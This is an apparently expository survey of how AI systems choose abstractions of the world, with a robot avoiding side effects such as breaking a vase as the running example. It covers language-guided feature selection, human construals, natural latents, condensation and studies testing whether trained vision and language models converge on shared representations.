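If the first network is trained separately, on the concept labels alone, training no longer rewards it for encoding colour. Colour could still leak through if green vases are harder to recognise and so get lower scores. Rounding the scores doesn't fully prevent leakage either, because with many concepts the pattern of zeros and ones can reveal things that no single concept names, especially if some concepts are irrelevant to the outcome.

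Naming a concept also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. If every intact vase in the training images is blue, the network can learn to score how blue a vase is under the label "intact", and the concept then has the same confound as the reward did.

### Letting a language model choose the features

Listing the relevant features for every new task takes time. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, have a language model do it. A user types a command, such as "Bring me something to drink water out of", and the system builds an abstraction for it:

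1. It converts the camera image into a list of objects and their properties.
2. The language model, GPT-4 in these experiments, selects the ones that are relevant to the command.
3. The system converts the selection back into an image that shows only the relevant objects.

The robot then learns the task by imitating demonstrations, using these simplified images.

The simulated tasks had 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. For each of these, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about whether the target object could have that type, colour or texture. They tested 13 tasks with 10 to 50 demonstrations each. Robots that used the resulting abstractions were consistently more successful than robots that learned from the full images, and did about as well as robots that used features people had chosen by hand. In a study with 18 participants, choosing features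 by hand took significantly longer than checking GPT-4's suggestions.

The abstractions also helped when the test differed from the training, for example when objects had new colours or a distracting object was present. A robot that had learned to fetch a tomato or an apple on command could respond to "Bring me a fruit". On a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, one demonstration was enough for each of two tasks. Most failures happened because the software that describes images didn't describe an object well.

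GPT-4's suggestions in the participant study contained some mistakes. When asked for a vowel with multiple colours on it, GPT-4 accepted plain yellow and plain dark green. The researchers' reference lists also had a mistake, as their list of consonants for another task left out the letter T, which GPT-4 had included.

This method finds what a task needs, so it has the same limit as abstractions derived from a task's reward. When the command was to sweep a block without touching a pan, the abstraction kept the pan because the user had mentioned it. If the command is to cross a room, a vase in the room isn't a target and nobody has mentioned it, so the system may remove it from the image. A designer could instead ask the language model which objects the owner would mind losing. It can probably answer that for an ordinary vase, but it has no information that a chipped mug was a present from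 the owner's grandmother.

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) makes the abstraction depend on the user's preferences as well as the command. Both versions still require features that a person or program can put into words, which Peng and colleagues note is harder for things like relative position.

### People also leave things out

All of these methods treat people as a source of information about which features matter, but people simplify the world too. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a study that appeared in *Nature* in 2022, proposed that we choose what to think about by weighing its usefulness against the effort. They define the value of a simplified picture, or *construal*, as

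value = how well the resulting plan works in the real situation − number of things considered

Suppose each step of a walk takes one unit of effort, and so does keeping an object in mind. If overlooking a vase would add two steps to your walk, including it in your plan has a net value of 2 − 1 = 1, so it is worth including. If the vase is by the wall, away from your route, overlooking it adds no steps. Including it then has a net value of 0 − 1 = −1, so it is better left out.

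To test this, they had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes on a screen, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings tended to be high for obstacles that were worth considering according to the model and low for the others, even though all the obstacles were visible.

To test whether people simply remember whatever is near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best path but still affected which path was best. After finishing, participants saw two possible obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

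Other participants looked at the same patterns without planning a route, or followed a trail of markers along a route someone else had planned. Their memories didn't fully account for the results. The model also remained a significant predictor after the researchers controlled for ten alternative explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and they tended to uncover the ones the model identified as useful.

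The experiments measured what people attend to, not what they value. Someone who ignores a vase while planning a walk may still be upset if it breaks. This makes it risky to ask people only once what matters. An owner who is thinking about how to cross a room may mention the door and forget the vase by the wall. The next day, while arranging flowers, they may do the reverse.

Demonstrations have the same problem. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives the example of a driver who attends only to the car they are overtaking, and so may plan a manoeuvre that risks hitting another car in the passing lane. A program that assumes drivers notice everything could infer that this driver doesn't mind the risk. The paper builds limited attention into the inference, so that the program can allow for the possibility that the driver left the other car out of their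 plan.

How a robot asks can also help. If it asks the owner to list everything important, the answer depends on what the owner happens to think of. Asking "May I break this vase?" brings the vase to the owner's attention, but the robot can ask this only if its own description includes the vase.

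## Does the world itself favour some abstractions?

So far, the robot's description has included the vase only if a task required it or a person remembered to mention it. The world itself might provide another reason to include some differences. Some differences in a room last for hours or show up in many places at once, while others vanish within seconds, regardless of who is watching or what they want.

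The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has built a research programme on this idea, under the name *natural abstraction hypothesis*. The hypothesis combines three claims:

- A short summary of one part of the world usually captures nearly everything that part can reveal about distant parts.
- Many different kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same summaries.
- Most ordinary human concepts, such as "tree" or "vase", are summaries of this kind.

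The first claim fits a mouse running from a cat. The cat's position and direction affect what happens to the mouse, but noise drowns out the effect of any single hair's movement. Some of the claims could be true while others are false, though. Short summaries might exist even if minds with different needs use different ones, and AI systems might agree with one another on summaries that people have no words for.

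Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to how quickly babies learn words. If "vase" could name any set of the original room's 98,304 states, it would have 2⁹⁸³⁰⁴ possible meanings. Each example of a state that is or isn't a "vase" state rules out half of the remaining meanings, so a child would need 98,304 examples. Real babies need a handful, so they must favour a few meanings before they hear the word. But human babies have similar brains, so this is better evidence that people favour the same meanings than that a robot would favour them too.

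### What survives in a gas

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) illustrates the first claim with a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. The uncertainty therefore grows exponentially, until the observer's measurements are almost no help in working out where any molecule is or how fast it is moving.

Suppose each collision between air molecules multiplies the uncertainty in their velocities by ten. An observer who knows the velocities to 20 decimal places will no longer know them after about 20 collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Knowing them to 40 places would only delay this by another 20 collisions.

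Collisions can't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a short time, these few quantities give predictions as good as any observer can make. Wentworth argues that this holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it follows from the chaotic motion of the gas and hardly depends on the observer's mind. More generally, according to the related Telephone Theorem, information that travels far in time or space must be approximately conserved.

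If the same thing happens to dust in a draughty room, we have a reason to ignore the dust, and that reason doesn't come from the robot's task or the owner's wishes.

### Mediation and redundancy

A *latent variable* is one that nobody observes directly but that a model posits to explain what people do observe. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ *natural* over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

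- *Mediation*: once you know Λ, the two observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Here H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. You can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting the details of another.

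Suppose a vase is equally likely to be blue or green, and we look at two patches of it. Each patch also has a brush stroke that slants left or right at random. The two patches share one bit of information, the colour, and each has one bit of its own, the slant of its stroke.

| Candidate latent | Bits | Mediates? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No | Yes |
| Colour | 1 | Yes | Yes |
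| First patch's brush stroke | 1 | No | No |
| Colour and first patch's brush stroke | 2 | Yes | No |

Only the colour meets both conditions. This follows from the central theorem: if Λ′ is redundant and Λ mediates between the observations, then Λ determines Λ′.

To see why, suppose that after learning Λ we still don't know whether the vase is blue or green. Each patch could then be either colour, and because the patches are independent given Λ, there would be some chance that the first is blue and the second green. But either patch alone reveals the vase's colour, so the two must always agree. So Λ must determine the colour.

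A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains all of its information, and it is also the largest redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same observations carry the same information.

Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the same fact can be determined with certainty from either observation alone, and the two observations are independent given that fact.

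### When the observations contain errors

Now suppose the light is poor, so each patch independently appears the wrong colour 5% of the time. If we ignore the brush strokes, any combination of two readings is possible, so the two readings no longer share a fact that each reveals with certainty. No exact natural latent exists, but the true colour is approximately one.

It still mediates perfectly, because the errors are independent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the true colour after seeing one patch:

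H(Λ | X₁) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

Wentworth and Lorell prove that the theorem survives such errors. A mediator leaves an uncertainty about the redundant variable of at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

Each of the two observations contributes its own redundancy error, so the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.29, or about 0.57 bits. Because the colour has only 1 bit of entropy, the theorem allows another agent's mediator to leave more than half of the uncertainty about it unresolved.

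If each observation covers three patches instead of one, the redundancy error falls to 0.04 bits and the bound to 0.09. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations for this reason. To apply the theorem to 1,000 rolls of a biased die, they suggest treating the rolls as two batches of 500, because the bound gets worse as the number of observations grows.

They also work out the case of a coin with an unknown bias. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually agree unless the coin is almost fair. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

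### Translating between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell mainly want to know whether one agent can express its concepts in terms of another's. Suppose the owner describes the vase by its colour, while the robot describes it by its paint batch. There are 40 batches, each either blue or green. Once you know the batch, one patch reveals nothing more about the other, so the batch is a mediator and must determine the colour. The owner's concept therefore translates into the robot's, but not the reverse, because many batches share a colour.

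The owner has this guarantee for every mediator the robot might use if and only if the owner's latent is natural. The "only if" part has a short proof. The robot might use the whole first patch as its latent. This counts as a mediator, because once you know the first patch, looking at it again can't reveal anything more about the second. For the guarantee to hold, the first patch alone must then determine the owner's latent. The robot could also use the second patch, so that patch alone must determine it too, and these two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

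The theorem assumes that:

- both agents make the same predictions about the two observations;
- both divide what they observe into the same X₁ and X₂;
- each agent's latent accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

The agents may disagree about everything else. But an AI system that predicts the observations better than its owner does will fail the first condition, at least for those observations.

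The guarantee can also be weak. A robot that stores a raw picture of the first patch "has" the colour in the sense that some function of the picture gives it, even if the robot never computes that function. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to find out which of their words refer to the same latent. They expect agents with limited memory or bandwidth to move towards natural latents, because the smallest mediator takes the least memory and bandwidth to pass on. This is reasonable to expect of efficient systems, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

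### The same room an hour later

We can also take the two observations at different times. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which one part of the state almost always stays the same while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The part that stays the same is approximately a natural latent between the earlier state and the later one.

Our draughty room is such a system. We leave out the robot's position and assume that each of the other thirteen features is equally likely to have either value. Over an hour, the vase and the door stay as they are, while the draught re-randomises the dust in all eleven cells. The room has 13 bits of entropy at both the start and the end, but only 2 bits, the states of the vase and the door, persist from one to the other, and these are a natural latent.

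In the first count of changes, we had to choose whether to drop the dust. Here, whether the dust is dropped depends on how the air moves. If the air is still, the dust stays where it is and the natural latent contains all 13 bits. A permanent scratch on the floor would be in the natural latent whether or not the air moved.

The robot's own behaviour also affects how natural a feature is by this test. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of breaking an intact vase during the hour. The later view then leaves 0.24 bits of uncertainty about whether the vase was intact at the start, so that feature is no longer perfectly redundant. A clumsier robot would make the feature we want to protect even less natural. A designer would therefore do better to look for natural latents in the room as it is when the robot is absent.

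A second difficulty is that a natural latent is unique only in the information it carries. It therefore determines which states to merge, but not how to count the differences that remain. For example, "vase and door" carries the same 2 bits as "vase and XOR", where XOR is true when exactly one of "the vase is whole" and "the door is open" is true. Under the second encoding, breaking the vase still counts as two changes because it flips both bits.

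### Sorting latents by what they help explain

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, also from 2025, goes further by sorting latent variables according to which observations they help explain. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a guest asks one or more questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The only thing to minimize is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

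A notebook on differential equations might have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If we copied the equations into a separate notebook for each subject, a guest who asked about both would pay for them twice.

In the mathematical version, the questions are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. For a set of questions Q,

cost(Q) = sum of H(Λ_A | Λ_B for every B that contains A and more)

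where A runs over the tag sets that share at least one question with Q. The condition inside H means that a notebook can rely on those with wider tags, which the clerk will have fetched anyway. The cost can never be lower than the entropy of the answers, H(Q). A condensation is *perfect* if its cost equals this minimum for every possible set of questions.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through an example with three words. A coin flip chooses the topic, animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic is 1 bit, and each word adds 1 more. The table compares three ways of storing this information.

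| Question | Minimum | Each word stored whole | Topic tagged with all three words | Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the third cost column to the right of "Question" reaches every minimum by giving the topic the right tags. In the last column, the first word's notebook must also include the topic, so the clerk sometimes reads it twice.

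The score also gives a reason to prefer "door" to "XOR". Suppose the questions concern two photographs of the vase and two of the door. If we store the features "vase" and "door", the clerk needs 1 bit to answer a question about the door. If we store "vase" and "XOR" instead, the clerk needs 2 bits, because it takes both features to work out whether the door is open. The XOR feature looks artificial here because no single photograph shows it.

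### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat proved that, for any two perfect condensations of the same variables and any set of tags, the notebooks that carry all of those tags, taken together, hold the same information in both condensations. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, the agreement is approximate.

Natural latents are a special case of this setup with two levels. One notebook, tagged with every observation, holds the natural latent, and each observation has a private notebook for everything else.

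Condensation can also handle cases that have no exact natural latent. Suppose two vases from one set always share a colour, each stands in one of four places, and we have two photographs of each. The colour is redundant across all four photographs but doesn't mediate between them, because two photographs of the same vase also share its location. A condensation uses three notebooks, one for the colour and one for each vase's location.

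But perfect condensation isn't always possible either. Suppose the vase and door features are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, and we want to answer questions about "vase", "door" and "XOR". Any one of these takes 1 bit, any two take 2 bits, and all three still take 2, because any two determine the third.

In a perfect condensation, any notebook with only one tag would have to be empty, because answering three questions requires reading no more bits than answering two. But a question about just one feature must leave 1 of the 2 bits unread, and that bit has to be in the notebook shared by the other two features. The same is true for each feature, so the notebooks would have to hold at least 3 bits between them, which contradicts the total of 2.

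In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for weaker conditions that still produce agreement. One example uses a bag of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of rolls from two dice. If each die contributes to enough observations, we can infer its bias even after removing a few of them. Under conditions like these, the latents in two condensations should match one to one if the sets of tags differ enough from one another.

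In other cases, the match is looser. In a random walk, where a position moves up or down by chance at each step, two people can summarise the path by recording the position at different times. Their records won't match one to one, but a few of one person's recorded positions give a good estimate of each of the other's. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples than the dice and considers several choices in the current definition somewhat arbitrary. Kirchner computed the score for small language models but had not yet tested whether two good condensations agree.

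### The questions chosen at the start

The theory takes the list of questions as given. Demski prefers to treat the starting variables as questions of interest instead of raw observations, because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. If no question depends on the vase, the vase won't appear in the best set of notebooks. A designer who wants it in the description must include a question that depends on it, much as a designer using bisimulation must include a reward that does.

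The list also affects which features look artificial. Suppose a warning lamp lights when the XOR feature is true, and our photographs show the vase and the lamp instead of the vase and the door. We can then read the XOR feature from the lamp alone, but we need 2 bits, the vase and the lamp, to work out the state of the door.

Eisenstat thinks this kind of theory describes what agents can have in common, without assuming one correct way to represent the world. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective in this respect. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation still gives a correct set of latents, up to relabelling, whenever its conditions hold. The two positions are compatible if we read this result as holding only for a given set of questions.

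Demski's own reservations are about how the model measures efficiency. It counts the work of fetching text but not of storing it or thinking about it. It also relies on guests asking several questions at once. If they asked one at a time, the most efficient arrangement would be a separate compressed answer to each question, and there would be no reason to share anything between answers.

### How the observations are divided

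Natural latents similarly depend on the starting variables. In the earlier example without brush strokes or errors, the two patches always have the same colour. We can instead record the colour of the first patch and whether the second matches it. This loses no information, but the second variable is now always "yes", so the two variables share no information. The colour is therefore no longer a natural latent over them.

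One reply is that physics provides a preferred division. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat separate regions of space as separate variables, and a description that mixes distant regions is contrived. Recoding each region separately does not change the natural latent, which depends only on the information in each observation.

This rules out the trick with the patches, but it may also rule out reasonable descriptions. Physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, and every one of those variables depends on the whole cloud.

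The right division can also depend on the concept. Suppose the owner has a set of six cups. You can't tell from any single cup that there are six, so "the set is complete" isn't redundant over the cups. But it is redundant over time, because you could count the cups in the room either now or in an hour. A system that looked for natural latents only across space would miss this concept.

### Dependence on the observer

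Pressure is a good summary of a gas for someone whose instruments measure only large-scale quantities, but it doesn't help someone who cares only about the position of one molecule. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that no other summary would help that person either, because after a short time the information needed to predict the molecule's position can't be obtained.

This is a good answer to differences in goals, but a weaker one to differences in senses. A robot with an infrared camera starts from different observations than a person does and may summarise them differently. It might track a warm patch on the floor where somebody has been sitting, which a person would not notice.

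The better reply is that capable agents extend their senses. People can't see infrared light, but they built thermal cameras when they had a use for them. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will need also has a reason to learn many abstractions, like a player who won't learn the goal of a game until near the end. These arguments make it plausible that capable, general-purpose agents share many abstractions. They apply less to a robot that only crosses rooms.

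A different criticism comes from the philosophy of physics. Physicists define the entropy of a gas by dividing its possible detailed states into cells, but the laws of motion don't fix the size of the cells. Temperature is the average energy of motion in a dilute gas but something else in radiation. Standard derivations also assume that molecules barely interact, which isn't true in a liquid.

The first two points only slightly weaken the case for natural latents. The total energy doesn't depend on how we divide up the states, and a natural latent only has to be recoverable from each part, whatever the parts are made of. The limited scope is a bigger problem. A gas in equilibrium is an easy case because chaos has had time to erase almost all other information about its earlier state. The theorems show what follows if a natural latent exists, but not how often one exists in kitchens, economies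 or conversations. If AI systems trained on human photographs and text share our concepts, the training data may also be part of the reason, so separating the explanations requires measurements of trained networks.

The definitions also ignore how long a computation takes. Suppose one observation is the product of two huge prime numbers and the other is the two primes. Each determines the other, so the primes are an exact natural latent over the pair. But an agent that sees only the product might take impractically long to find the primes. Two agents could therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem and still be unable to translate in practice.

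### What the theory does not yet provide

Some early criticism concerned results that held only in infinitely large systems. The theorems of 2025 cover finite ones and allow for errors, so they answer much of it. Wentworth still lists several gaps in what the theory can derive from the physical world:

- It can identify which variables belong in a high-level description, but says little about the laws that connect them.
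- It determines what information a summary must contain, but not which way of representing that information is natural.
- It doesn't explain how to generate a realistic detailed state from a summary.
- It doesn't explain why people describe so many systems, from circuits to software, with diagrams of boxes and connecting lines.

The first gap matters for side effects. To avoid breaking the vase, the robot needs to know that driving into it will break it, and it can't learn this just by finding that the vase and the door are natural variables. The second gap is part of the encoding problem that the XOR feature raised. Wentworth notes that researchers can sometimes separate a summary into components by checking which component is natural over which physical parts, as we did with photographs of the vase and the door.

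A commenter on Wentworth's update offers a possible explanation for the gap about diagrams that favours neither the world nor the theory. People may draw simple diagrams because they can't follow many interacting causes at once. A computer simulation can reproduce methanol's freezing point of −98°C, but nobody draws a diagram to explain why it isn't −96°C, because the diagram would need far too many arrows for anyone to understand. If the commenter is right, our concepts are simple partly because our minds are limited, and a system with a larger working memory might use more complex ones.

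Other commenters think the theory groups together things that differ in important ways. One distinguishes a particular object, such as the tree outside a window, from a general concept, such as "tree". The parts of one tree share its location, while different trees share features such as bark and leaves. The same definition can cover both cases if we choose different observations for each, but someone still has to choose them.

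### Natural features that nobody values

If a robot does find the natural features of a room, it then has a list that includes the vase, even though no task required it and nobody mentioned it. In the draughty room, the robot can ask the owner about two features instead of thirteen.

Knowing which variables are redundant doesn't tell us which ones people care about. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a redundant variable is the colour of a bicycle, which we can read from any small patch of a picture of it. A vase's colour is just as easy to read, but its owner may not care about it. If the robot measured change by counting bits, repainting the vase would be as large a change as breaking it or opening the door, since each changes a 1-bit feature.

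We also can't separate the vase from rubbish by how well its parts hold together. Suppose a whole vase can stand in any of the twelve cells. Its top and bottom halves are always in the same cell, so their positions share log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of information. If the robot breaks the vase and scatters the halves at random, they share none. Tearing an empty crisp packet in two and scattering the halves loses the same 3.6 bits, so this measure separates the vase from the dust but not from the crisp packet.

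Some valuable things don't show up in the features a robot would find. If the robot breaks an heirloom vase and replaces it with a perfect copy, every patch looks the same as before. The owner would still mind because of the original's history, which might exist only in the owner's memory.

A measure that favoured redundant information would give the least protection to some of the things that most need it, such as the only copy of a photograph, which is easier to destroy by accident than information stored in many places. Comparing the room at two times would bring the photograph back into the description, but it would also bring in every lasting scratch and stain.

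Human values raise a harder problem. Wentworth hopes that a theory of abstraction will let researchers look through an AI system's internal concepts, find one that would make a good goal, and direct the system towards it. A commenter on the update objects that concepts such as "love" and "humour" may be much less natural for an AI system than for humans, because they depend on how a particular kind of mind works. Another commenter adds that a system could have such a concept even if nobody could point to it.

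The theory can perhaps deal with this by treating people as part of the world. If one person in an audience laughs at a joke, the others probably will too, so "this joke is funny" is partly redundant across the audience. The concept would therefore be useful to any system that predicts human behaviour. In general, a concept that is arbitrary in a world without people can become natural once enough people act on it.

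But this only covers reactions that the system can observe or predict. The first commenter is worried about how people's values would develop as they learned and thought more, which may also depend on the details of human minds. An AI system could accurately predict which jokes people laugh at today and still extend the idea of humour to new cases in a way no person would.

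## Do trained networks arrive at the same abstractions?

The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which two agents must share a concept, but it doesn't show whether real AI systems meet them. A more direct test is to train networks in different ways and compare their embeddings. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that these embeddings are becoming more alike. They hypothesize that networks trained with different data, goals and even kinds of input, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, a designer could expect any capable system to describe a room in much the same way.

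Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect trained networks to converge on the same abstractions. Fewer descriptions work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best description, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every observation captures everything about an event. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and they accept that this may limit convergence. They exempt special-purpose systems, which can take shortcuts, so the hypothesis doesn't cover a robot that only crosses rooms.

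### Counting shared neighbours

A vision model and a language model may use different numbers of dimensions, so we can't compare their embeddings directly. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each model places close together. They give images to the vision model and the images' captions to the language model, then find each item's k nearest neighbours in both. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common.

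Suppose we have four captioned photographs, and the models rank the other three as follows, nearest first.

| Item | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Blue vase | blue bowl, green vase, door | green vase, blue bowl, door |
| Green vase | blue vase, blue bowl, door | blue vase, blue bowl, door |
| Blue bowl | blue vase, green vase, door | blue vase, green vase, door |
| Door | green vase, blue vase, blue bowl | blue bowl, blue vase, green vase |

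With k = 1, the models match only on the green vase and the blue bowl, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. Random rankings would give an average overlap of 1/3. With k = 2, the overlap rises to 0.875, but the chance level also rises, to 2/3. With k = 3, the overlap is always 1 because there are only three other items.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better shared more nearest neighbours with vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16, though, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

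### Correcting for chance

Some similarity measures give a positive score even to networks that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. One is width, the number of values in an embedding, which affects *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). This global measure compares the similarities between all pairs of items and equals 1 if the two models' distances match up to a common scale. Even random embeddings get a positive CKA score, which rises with width.

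The other cause is depth. A network produces an embedding at each layer, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 opportunities for a match by chance, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions among the images many times and recompute the best match each time. They then set a threshold that the shuffled scores seldom exceed, typically 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

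(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, which is about 0.01 here regardless of the network's width. The models didn't agree on the distances between close neighbours, so Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near one another.

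### Neighbours among 15 million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then tested neighbour overlap by looking for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. For the 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10), the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million items.

In a small collection, both models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model may match a photograph of a car with a photograph of another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the caption with one about the same make of car, so their choices don't overlap even though both are sensible. Two vision models or two language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

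If k grows with the collection so that it always covers the nearest 1%, the overlap between vision and language stays about the same. The original experiment also used about 1%, or ten neighbours out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

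They also checked whether the original trend continues in newer language models. Alignment levelled off when they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued when they used two older measures of language ability.

### Shared links with different lengths

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so either the scale or the use of distances could explain their result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two by adding a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. After calibration, this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose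 with model size.

You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared neighbour or link the weight

e^(−|ln(distance in one model / distance in the other)| / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table shows the weight for a 10% difference in distance, and how much of each calibrated score remained on average.

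| τ | Weight for a 10% difference | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At the setting in the last row, even distances that differ by only 10% count as almost no agreement, so that result need not mean severe disagreement. The first two rows are roughly what we would see if the distances typically differed by 10–20%. That is fairly close, although it covers only the neighbours and links that both models share. The advantage of larger models also faded as the test became stricter, which is stronger evidence against convergence.

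### Ordering the tests

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued in October that these studies disagree because their tests differ in strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. From weakest to strongest, two models can have:

1. the same k nearest neighbours for each item;
2. the same ranking of all other items by distance from each item;
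3. the same order for all the distances between items;
4. the same distances up to a common scale;
5. exactly the same distances.

A pair that passes the third test has the same spanning tree. A pair that passes only the first two may not, and a pair with the same tree may fail either of them. Huh and colleagues claim convergence in the sense of the fifth test, but their main evidence comes from the first.

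Our dusty room shows how a pair of networks can pass one test and fail another. If we leave out the door and the robot's position, the vase and the eleven dusty cells give 4,096 states. Suppose networks A and B both measure the distance between two states by adding up their differences. A difference in one cell's dust counts as 1 in both networks, while a difference in the vase counts as 2 in A and 10 in B.

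In both networks, the eleven nearest neighbours of any state are the states that differ from it in one cell of dust, so the overlap at k = 11 is 1. The spanning trees also match if we break ties in the same way. But network A places a broken vase nearer than three stirred cells, while network B places it further away, so they fail the second test and every stronger one.

The ordering also helps explain the result with 15 million items. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the same k gives a finer test. When Shi and colleagues increased a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Copies of one language model trained from different random starting points kept almost the same overlap. This fits the finding of Koepke and colleagues, who had also described the larger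 collection as a finer test.

The spanning-tree result mostly reflects shared nearest neighbours rather than global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those shared by the vision and language models. The number of other shared links exceeded chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that it increased with model size.

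### How calibration can remove a trend

Shi and colleagues also questioned the evidence against global convergence. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is highest where the embeddings vary in many independent directions. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the layer with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, even if the best real match is in another layer.

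Calibration can reverse the order of two models' scores. Suppose a small model has a best match of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20. Its calibrated score is 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. A larger model has a best match of 0.55, but one of its other layers raises the threshold to 0.35, so its calibrated score is 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31.

They found this effect in real models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with a vision model.

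| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the middle or last layer was instead chosen in advance, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. Global convergence may therefore have disappeared because of the calibration method.

That leaves open whether global convergence is real. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on only three model sizes. A seemingly minor change in how the embeddings were prepared also reversed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and even for neighbour overlap, from 0.84 to −0.92.

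### Networks that predict the results of actions

Photographs and captions describe situations, but a side-effect measure has to compare the results of different actions. *World models* predict those results, so they are a more relevant test. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied versions of DINO-WM, the planning system that predicts future embeddings. Each version had a different fixed image encoder, but all used the same design for the predictor, the part that learns what actions do. The five simulated tasks included navigating a maze, pushing an object and handling rope.

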